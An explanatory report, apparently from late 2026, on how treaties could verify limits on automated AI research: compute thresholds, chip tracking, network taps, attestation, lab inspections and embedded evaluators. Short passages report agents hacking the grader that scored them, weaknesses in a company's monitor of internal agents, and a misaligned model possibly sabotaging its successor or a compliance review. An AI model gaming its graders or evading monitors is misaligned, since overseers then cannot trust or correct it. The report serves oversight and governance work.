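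Direct tests of AI agents suggest that their skill used to limit them more than computing power did. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026) compared OpenAI's Codex agent on eight H100s with the same agent on weaker A6000 chips. The more powerful hardware brought no consistent improvement, and an automated reviewer's average rating of the work fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper attributes this to the agent's poor experimental design.

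By October, some agents were designing experiments better than human experts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and up to 40 hours on one H100 for each attempt. The model chose and interpreted the experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same result. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. Frontier models' efficiency on this measure had been doubling every three months since December 2025.

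Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thinking could replace experiments. They changed the scaffold so that an older model, Opus 5.0, kept working through its ideas between experiments instead of waiting. This made the model an estimated 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain.

These results show that AI can make good use of a small amount of compute, at least on problems where solutions can be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a newly invented method, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The experiment is good evidence that AI can combine and adjust known methods with little compute, but it provides little evidence about whether AI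 could invent a method as important as the Transformer using one chip.

### Training a new frontier model

A group with a few chips cannot train a new frontier model with current methods. The table shows how long eight H100s running at full speed would take for each kind of work. Actual times would be longer.

| Work | Compute | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the software around a model | No training | None for training |
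| One PostTrainBench run | Up to 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 75 minutes |
| The original Transformer experiments | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 83 minutes |
| The most that half of Barnett's 36 innovations used | 10^21 FLOP | 35 hours |
| The Chinchilla experiments | 10^23 FLOP | 5 months |
| The median innovation in 2028, if the trend continues | 10^24 FLOP | 4 years |
| Training Mythos Preview (speculative estimate) | 10^27 FLOP | 4,000 years |

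Limits on large training runs could therefore restrict the last step of the loop, in which a developer uses the improved methods to build a new frontier model, but they would restrict the earlier research much less. A small group could spend years post-training downloaded models and testing new methods, then pass the most promising methods to a government or company with a data centre. The recipient would need only the ideas and some code, and could run the large-scale tests that the group could not. For this reason, Barnett expects that compute caps will have to be combined with other measures, such as legal limits on the research itself.

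## Finding AI chips and checking what they do

Caps on compute do little unless inspectors can find the chips and tell what they are doing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a model treaty that MIRI published that November. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it, but its chip controls are a useful worked example because they include specific numbers.

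### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft sorts training runs by their total compute:

- The parties ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- They ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training.
- Developers must report any other run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.
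- Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

The highest limit is just below the compute used to train leading open-weight models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit, many of them open-weight. The lower limit on post-training is meant to prevent large modifications to those models, so it matters most for self-improvement outside the big laboratories.

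The draft also requires any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. The limit covers memory as well as speed, and it applies to chips that share a location, are connected by fast links or work together on a task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it.

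Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, two of which would require licences, one from about 100 H100-equivalents and the other from about 1,000. A lower limit covers more of the work that self-improvement needs, but leaves many more sites to find. The paper cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s.

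### What 16 chips can do

Sixteen H100s, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% utilization, together perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about five years. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters, and its last column shows when the drafters expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

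| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues arrive at 7 days and two years for 16 chips, because they assume 50% use and a less precise number format that the H100 processes about twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, a violator would need years to train a new model at the 10^24 limit. Sixteen chips would exceed the post-training limit much sooner, in six months, or in about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. The hardware limit therefore does little to stop the owner of an exempt cluster from breaking the post-training ban. Compliance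 would depend on the owner's honesty or on somebody reporting the work.

Such a cluster could also run a large open-weight model to do research. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. The model would fit but leave little room for running experiments at the same time. The cluster could easily run small experiments like those behind half of Barnett's 36 innovations, but it would need thousands of years to train a new frontier model.

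If training methods keep improving threefold each year, the rate the drafters cite, then in four years an 18-day run could match what takes four years now on the same chips. The drafters therefore also want to restrict research into training methods and to let the agreement's technical body lower the hardware limit, for example to eight H100s.

### Locating existing chips and tracking new ones

The draft's procedure for existing chips begins with their owners:

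1. Owners report every cluster above the limit to their government.
2. The government compares the reports with sales records from chip makers, server makers and distributors, and inspects places that look suspicious.
3. Within 120 days, it moves the chips into declared sites or starts monitoring them where they are. It gives the technical body a register of their type, number and location, with serial numbers where it has them.
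4. Other parties check the government's work with satellites, electricity data, interviews and visits.
5. From then on, nobody may move chips without 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors certify their destruction.

The drafters demand a 120-day deadline, but their own schedule allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, the size a small covert group would be most likely to use. They do not expect satellites or electricity data to help find clusters that small, and rely instead on compulsory reporting, sales records, informants and surveillance of the black market.

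Most of these steps track chips rather than buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), gives two main reasons: covert data centres may be hard to detect, and several small ones can increasingly train a model together, so finding the biggest buildings would not be enough. Chips come from very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

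China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. Still, a factory for advanced chips would be far harder to hide than a room full of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect control of new chips to keep working even if the treaty's compute limits fall, and say existing undeclared chips are the bigger problem.

Existing export controls show how hard it is to trace chips through sales records after a resale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (median; 90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's compute. American authorities were worried enough to hide trackers in some shipments, as Nusca reported in *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025). If China joined an agreement, its police could help to find the smuggled chips, but Washington would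 still want its own evidence that the police had found them all.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the United States, would require location tracking on advanced AI chips. Six technology-tracking firms have endorsed it, according to OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), though such firms could gain business from the law. Location tracking would not show who is using a chip. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Such rentals are legal, and a tracker would correctly place the chips in Japan.

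### Data centres that nobody has declared

Large sites can be identified mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 MW and need cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The chillers for 1,000 H100s resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. That sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the differences in cooling. At the same power per chip, a 16-chip cluster would draw about 16 kW, and millions of ordinary commercial buildings use more.

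Paper records can trace more chips than satellites can. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Public sources are enough to trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but only 15% of the total to a particular building. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, though nobody has shown that one exists.

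The AI Futures Project, which has proposed a US–China deal called Plan A, is more optimistic. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. But if they found that share of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, about 300,000 would still be missing, enough for some 19,000 clusters of 16. A search thorough enough to rule out a giant secret data centre could therefore miss thousands of small clusters.

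A government that deliberately hides a site is harder to catch than a company that fails to report one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that ordinary detection mostly works for sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 under active concealment. Their 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge the seabed a less likely hiding place than underground or disguised sites on land.

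Their main reason also applies on land, because big training runs need constant repairs by hand. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A secret site of that size would need technicians, any of whom could reveal it. A 16-chip cluster would need very few people, possibly only its owner.

How much the missing chips matter depends on what the agreement allows everyone else to do. Plan A would let open, inspected projects keep advancing, and Rodriguez and Cox say in their summary of the plan that a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep up with those projects. The covert project might still be large, since a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery. Even that would be a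 small share of the world's chips, because the plan assumes there will be far more of them than today. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They want to freeze the frontier, which would leave a covert project with no faster competitor. A red line on self-improvement is closer to their case, since one successful violation might be enough to cause the harm the red line is meant to prevent.

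### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to determine whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, each of which could eventually verify compliance by itself. Three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are technical and use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. All six are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, not for a 16-chip cluster.

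Measuring network traffic helps distinguish training from inference because the two use the connections between chips differently. When many chips train one model, they constantly exchange adjustments to its weights. A group of chips running inference needs to send out little more than the model's answers. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections instead of only monitoring them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it, which would permit inference but make a large training run across many groups inefficient.

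Limiting the connections between groups of chips needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. But it works less well as researchers find ways to train over slow links, and it does not stop training inside a group. At 40% utilization, 128 H100s would reach the draft's limit on post-training in about 23 days, so limits on connections are much better at preventing the training of a new frontier model than the modification of an existing one.

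Inspectors can learn more by re-running samples of a data centre's work. The operator declares what its chips have done and keeps the records. Inspectors choose some of the declared jobs at random, run them again on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results match. They then add up the compute that all the declared jobs needed and compare it with the total, which they estimate from power meters and other sensors. If the two agree, there is no capacity left over for a secret training run.

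In practice the two will never agree exactly. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a 1% error leaves the work of 100 chips unexplained, which is six times the capacity of the largest cluster the draft exempts. Inspectors could still be confident that nobody had trained a frontier model there, but they could not rule out a modest programme of experiments or post-training.

On-chip attestation uses a chip's built-in features to provide evidence about it, such as where it is. The chip answers messages from servers in known places and signs each answer with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. Similar features could record which programs a chip has run. The method depends on keeping the key secret, since anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart describe a related device called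 a FlexHEG, a secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside the AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

| Tool | What it can establish | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | That declared chips are present and nobody has moved them | Needs physical access | Usable now |
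| Limits on connections between groups of chips | That chips are not training a large model together | Small groups can still train | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Power sensors and re-running samples | That declared work accounts for most of the compute | Leaves a margin of error; needs computers both sides trust | Needs more research |
| Network taps | What passed between the chips and their users, or among the chips | Must capture nearly all the traffic | Designs and cost estimates |
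| On-chip attestation | Where a chip is, and possibly what it ran | Stolen keys; distrust of the maker | Two to five years for strong versions; weaker ones in months |

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Forecasts of how long this will take vary. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that checks on data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The estimate for Plan A is one to two years.

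Work in 2026 has concentrated on equipment that inspectors could add to existing data centres. The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system built around network taps, which record traffic and turn it into hashes, short codes that would no longer match the record if anyone later altered it. Only the hashes leave the building. The inspecting country picks some at random, and the operator must feed the records behind those hashes into a sealed computer system with no outside connection. That system examines the records and releases only an answer in a form both sides agreed beforehand, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". Each country could build its own monitoring hardware, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

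The aim is to install such a system within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. It is still a design, and its second version is meant for experts to check for mistakes. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, taps are effective only if they intercept all, or almost all, communication with the chips. This requirement is especially demanding. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The request implies that these employees considered the existing tools insufficient.

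### Why self-improvement is harder to see than a large training run

Most of the self-improvement loop is inference and small training runs that would need no approval under the draft. These tools are best at detecting long runs on thousands of chips, and only the last step, training a successor, may involve one. Even a monitor that perfectly separated training from inference would classify much of the loop as permitted.

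Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying that nobody is creating a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They thought the problem was manageable because, as of August 2025, inference by existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. That assumption has held up poorly, since by October 2026 OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Scher and colleagues had warned that monitoring could become more expensive or even impossible if capabilities kept advancing before an agreement.

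Totals do not solve the problem either. Suppose a data centre runs a permitted coding model for thousands of customers, while a few hundred copies of the same model improve its successor's training code. The chips, software and power use may be identical for both, so inspectors have to examine what people asked the model to do and what it wrote. In the design based on network taps, using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose is the hardest violation to detect, and a system that could detect it could also detect secret training.

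Random sampling makes this easier than it sounds. If 1% of a data centre's records showed forbidden research, inspectors who checked 300 random records would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. But they might not recognise it, because code that makes training faster could belong to a new frontier model or to a permitted medical one, and a single record may not show which. Screening could also flag permitted work by mistake. The tap system's designers expect to screen millions of jobs a day. If the screening wrongly flagged one permitted job in a thousand, every million permitted jobs would produce a thousand false alarms, and a violator could dismiss a real alarm as another mistake.

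Inspectors could look for cruder signs first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests auditing the jobs that use the most compute, limiting how long agents may work on their own, and monitoring how much inference a company runs for its own use. A sharp rise in internal inference would show inspectors where to look, though it would not prove a breach. These checks require access to the company as well as to its chips, and they would not detect undeclared clusters.

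### Secrecy and cost

Reading the content of AI work would expose what companies and governments most want to protect, including model weights, training methods, customers' data and military projects. The technical answer is to keep records inside the monitored building and release only agreed conclusions. AI Frontiers argues that spies can already steal AI companies' secrets through staff, hacking and the hardware supply chain, so foreign inspectors would add less risk than people think. This is partly true, but a company that suspects some leakage may still refuse to give a rival state permanent access. The argument is much weaker for military data centres, whose owners have spent far more on keeping people out.

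The draft makes allowances for sensitive sites, which might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. That would make an agreement easier to sign, but physical inspection would be lightest at sites run by armies and intelligence agencies, which have the most experience of concealing their activities.

Governments also fear that monitoring could become a means of control. The draft lists remote deactivation among the methods that inspectors might use. Schneier reported in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) that China's cyber regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July 2025 over an allegation that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Beijing is unlikely to accept a treaty that requires the features it complained about. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action,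 and that monitoring should cover only large-scale AI. Limiting monitoring in this way protects universities and small companies, but it also exempts the small clusters that could do covert post-training.

Equipment for large sites looks affordable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and taps on its internal traffic about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion site, the external taps would cost under $1 million and the internal taps $20 million to $150 million. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar range for Plan A, which they estimate would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, on top of single-digit billions for the initial hardware. Nobody has yet installed these systems at scale, and the estimates come mostly from people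 who favour an agreement.

Owners would face a bigger cost if governments signed before the tools were ready. Under the draft, owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors must keep checking that those chips stay off. Leaving a data centre idle would cost its owner far more than 1.5% of its price, so companies that expect an agreement have a commercial reason to pay for the tools now.

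## Inspecting laboratories and research

To find out whether people still direct AI research, inspectors would have to look at what researchers and their AI agents do. A complete register of the world's chips would not show this. Scher lists 28 ways to check or support limits on AI research. He uses the draft superintelligence agreement as his example because it restricts research as well as chips, but he does not settle exactly which research governments should ban.

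| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; leaders' public insistence on compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organisations (12) | Automated code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on staff devices; monitoring of chip-design tools; monitoring of chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; records on request; tests for unexplained gains in capability; controlled workplaces |
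| Declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of inference; review of training data; monitoring of chips for forbidden experiments; restriction to approved models |
| Spread of models and knowledge (3) | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research; preventing their spread; securing algorithms and data |

Five of the 28 measures would make violations less likely but would not produce evidence of compliance: leaders' insistence, education and the three in the last row. Most of the others have a precedent in another field. Scher ranked them informally by cost and benefit, and he remains unsure how easy verification would be.

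### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A covert state project has good security and perhaps a secret data centre, and inspectors may not know the project exists. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is very good at AI development, but it generally obeys the law and inspectors know where to find it. Rogue academics and small groups have few resources and may act out of conviction. Scher expects them to progress slowly, or through a new approach to AI, if at all. That expectation looks less reliable now that agents can run efficient experiments on a single H100.

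Inspectors mainly have to check what a company does, but with the other two they first have to discover that there is anything to check. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Governments could conceivably track that many specialists, but not the tens of millions of people they would have to track if they included every software engineer.

### Evidence from people

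Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective at exposing covert projects. A whistleblower can report things that no sensor would detect, such as a manager approving agents' experiments without reading them, or a second training loop running on undeclared machines. Scher wants anonymous channels and strong incentives. His model is the American securities regulator's programme, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty would need another source of money, because a secret state project pays no fines. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. None of this helps against someone who works alone, and it may not help much against a small group whose members all believe in the project.

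Through interviews, inspectors can question people who would not come forward themselves. An inspector could ask several researchers separately how a training run began and who chose its goal, then compare their answers. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room could discourage honest answers. Interviews also miss anyone inspectors do not know to question.

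Intelligence agencies can look for people doing banned research by watching for unusual hiring or chip rentals. Scher expects AI research to be harder to spot than past weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are its only notable physical traces. Lone researchers may give themselves away by publishing their results. Once there is a suspect, a search can help even after the experiments have ended, because researchers usually keep notes and code. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants.

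### Evidence from inside a laboratory

An international inspectorate could station auditors full-time in the most capable laboratories, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Resident auditors would see whether people still debate what to try next or just approve what the AI agents propose. They would see little of what the company did at other sites, and they could not read all the code that hundreds of agents produce.

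Scher proposes that an AI system screen all of a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on compliance. It might tell human inspectors that a piece of code implements a new training method without showing them the code. This would cover the stage of the loop in which agents write changes to the training software. But inspectors would need proof that the laboratory had submitted all its code, and assurance that nobody could trick the reviewing model and that the model would not sabotage the review. The reviewer would also have to match each change to an approval, because the code does not show whether a person approved it.

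Logs of agent activity are the most direct evidence of whether an activity rule is being followed. A full log would show which agents proposed a change, launched the experiment and judged the result. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, could search these logs for forbidden research. Many companies already use classifiers to detect misuse of their models, and Scher thinks extending them to AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the classifiers cover everything would be much harder. Users or models may also disguise what they are doing, and covert projects would not hand over their logs.

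Inspectors could also review large training runs for methods that were unknown when the agreement began. Some methods bring gains only at scale, so inspectors could catch the results of secret research when somebody tried to use them in a monitored data centre. They would miss improvements that came from better data, and any successor model that a state trained in a secret data centre. Scher suggests checking training data separately, for instance if a treaty limits how much of it AI may generate, but the methods for proving which data a developer used need more research.

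Inspectors could also test models for unexplained gains. If an agreement froze compute and methods, models should stop improving, and a clear rise in scores would suggest that someone had broken a limit. Inspectors need a copy of the model, so they cannot test one that they do not know about. They also need early access. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, and that tests of the finished model could not have caught it. A misaligned model used inside a company might also try to corrupt its successor long before any release.

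Even a real gain can be hard to explain. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles. An inspector who saw only the doubling could not tell how much of it came from automation, so a capability gain is better grounds for an investigation than proof of a violation.

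### Questions for one declared laboratory

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that is better than its predecessor, under a treaty that requires a named person to approve the goal, budget and test of success for such work. An inspector would ask:

1. Who approved the run, and when? The approval should predate the run, and the approver should be able to explain the goal and the budget.
2. What did the agents change after the approval? The laboratory would produce the code, data and settings from before and after the run and identify who or what made each change, including any change to the test of success.
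3. Can the inspector trust the records? Other evidence of the same events, such as power use, staff messages and the finished model, should agree with them.

The reliability of the records is the hardest of these to establish. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of the laboratory's code, which would reveal later alterations but would not prove that the original entries were complete. He also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. Under American law, chief executives already have to certify their companies' accounts and face criminal penalties for false statements. Signed statements take little effort, but Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

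Records can mislead even when nobody intends it. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, largely because of other evidence, but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate. An inspector would therefore need the individual responses as well as the company's summary.

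Inspectors would also need the right to complete their checks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that, during METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. A treaty inspectorate could hardly allow this, since inspectors would not know whether the laboratory had something to hide.

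The agents may be unreliable too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Laboratories should therefore store their logs and tests where the agents cannot change them, and inspectors should check this.

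### What the companies have offered

In that essay, published in September 2026, Amodei proposes slowing AI improvement without halting it. He wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order, and Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

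Amodei says the evaluators are key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The banking comparison is limited because bank supervisors answer to a public authority, whereas METR is a private nonprofit that Anthropic invited in.

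OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer on September 12, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out what such access should involve, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for at least the following:

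- Companies should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company should admit several evaluation organisations and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may request redactions only within a time limit and to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
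- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue in such cases.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who assess risks, including candid one-on-one conversations with employees.

Anthropic has met some of these conditions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, it announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research began before Amodei made his pledge and ended two weeks after the announcement, so it is only a partial test of the new arrangement. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended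 on it. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The Forum's exception for intellectual property would probably cover much of that information, so meeting the Forum's conditions might not have let the public see much more.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from partway through training. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to check, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of Altman's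 pledge of employee-level access. The initial assessments cover training and internal use, which are the right stages to check for a limit on self-improvement, but OpenAI says their purpose is to check alignment and safeguards and does not list measuring how much of its research is done by AI as an aim.

Publication terms have improved since June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the November agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

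Evaluators' independence remains a problem. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's standard because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also worries that evaluators will soften their findings to keep their access. Both concerns arose at Anthropic, where one member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect future access. A treaty that gave inspectors a legal right of entry would remove the fear of losing access, though it would still need rules about job offers.

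### Whether staff can speak freely

Inspectors learn less from visiting a laboratory if its employees are afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the three researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers fear that the company's communications about their dismissals have discouraged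 open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI has not explained exactly what the researchers did wrong, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. On either account, the company decided for itself whether its employees had shared too much. Colleagues who saw the result might reasonably choose to say less to evaluators, even if OpenAI acted properly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint earlier, telling Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. These accounts come from people in dispute with the company, and they don't show how most employees feel.

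The November agreement also limits how evaluators can use what employees tell them. Apollo may not publish information from those discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against rumours but gives OpenAI some control over the most candid evidence. If the company refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Treaty inspectors could avoid part of this problem by reporting confidentially to the treaty body. Governments would have to define in advance what employees may tell inspectors and protect employees from dismissal for these disclosures. Where the inspectors are foreign officials, governments would also have to exempt the disclosures from secrecy laws.

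### What automation changes

Automation reduces the number of people who could report a violation. Suppose a secret project employs 100 people and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With five people, the chance is about 10%. The true figures would depend on how the project chose its staff, and a smaller team is easier to fill with loyal people. Scher points out that once AI becomes good enough at research, a project still needs chips but no longer needs experts. Inspectors then have no experts to interview or persuade to talk.

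Inspectors can monitor AI agents much more closely than they can monitor people. Recording every command that an agent runs raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a researcher types, and the agent has no private life to expose. Some privacy concerns would remain, because agents' logs would still contain instructions from people. Although automation mostly helps the violator in a covert project, in a declared laboratory it might leave inspectors with a better record than human research does, provided that nobody can tamper with that record.

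A treaty could try to keep human experts necessary for AI research. Scher gives the example of limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research. Such a rule would also make models much less useful to programmers. It would come late, since OpenAI's agents already complete many research tasks unaided.

### Academic freedom, trade secrets and surveillance

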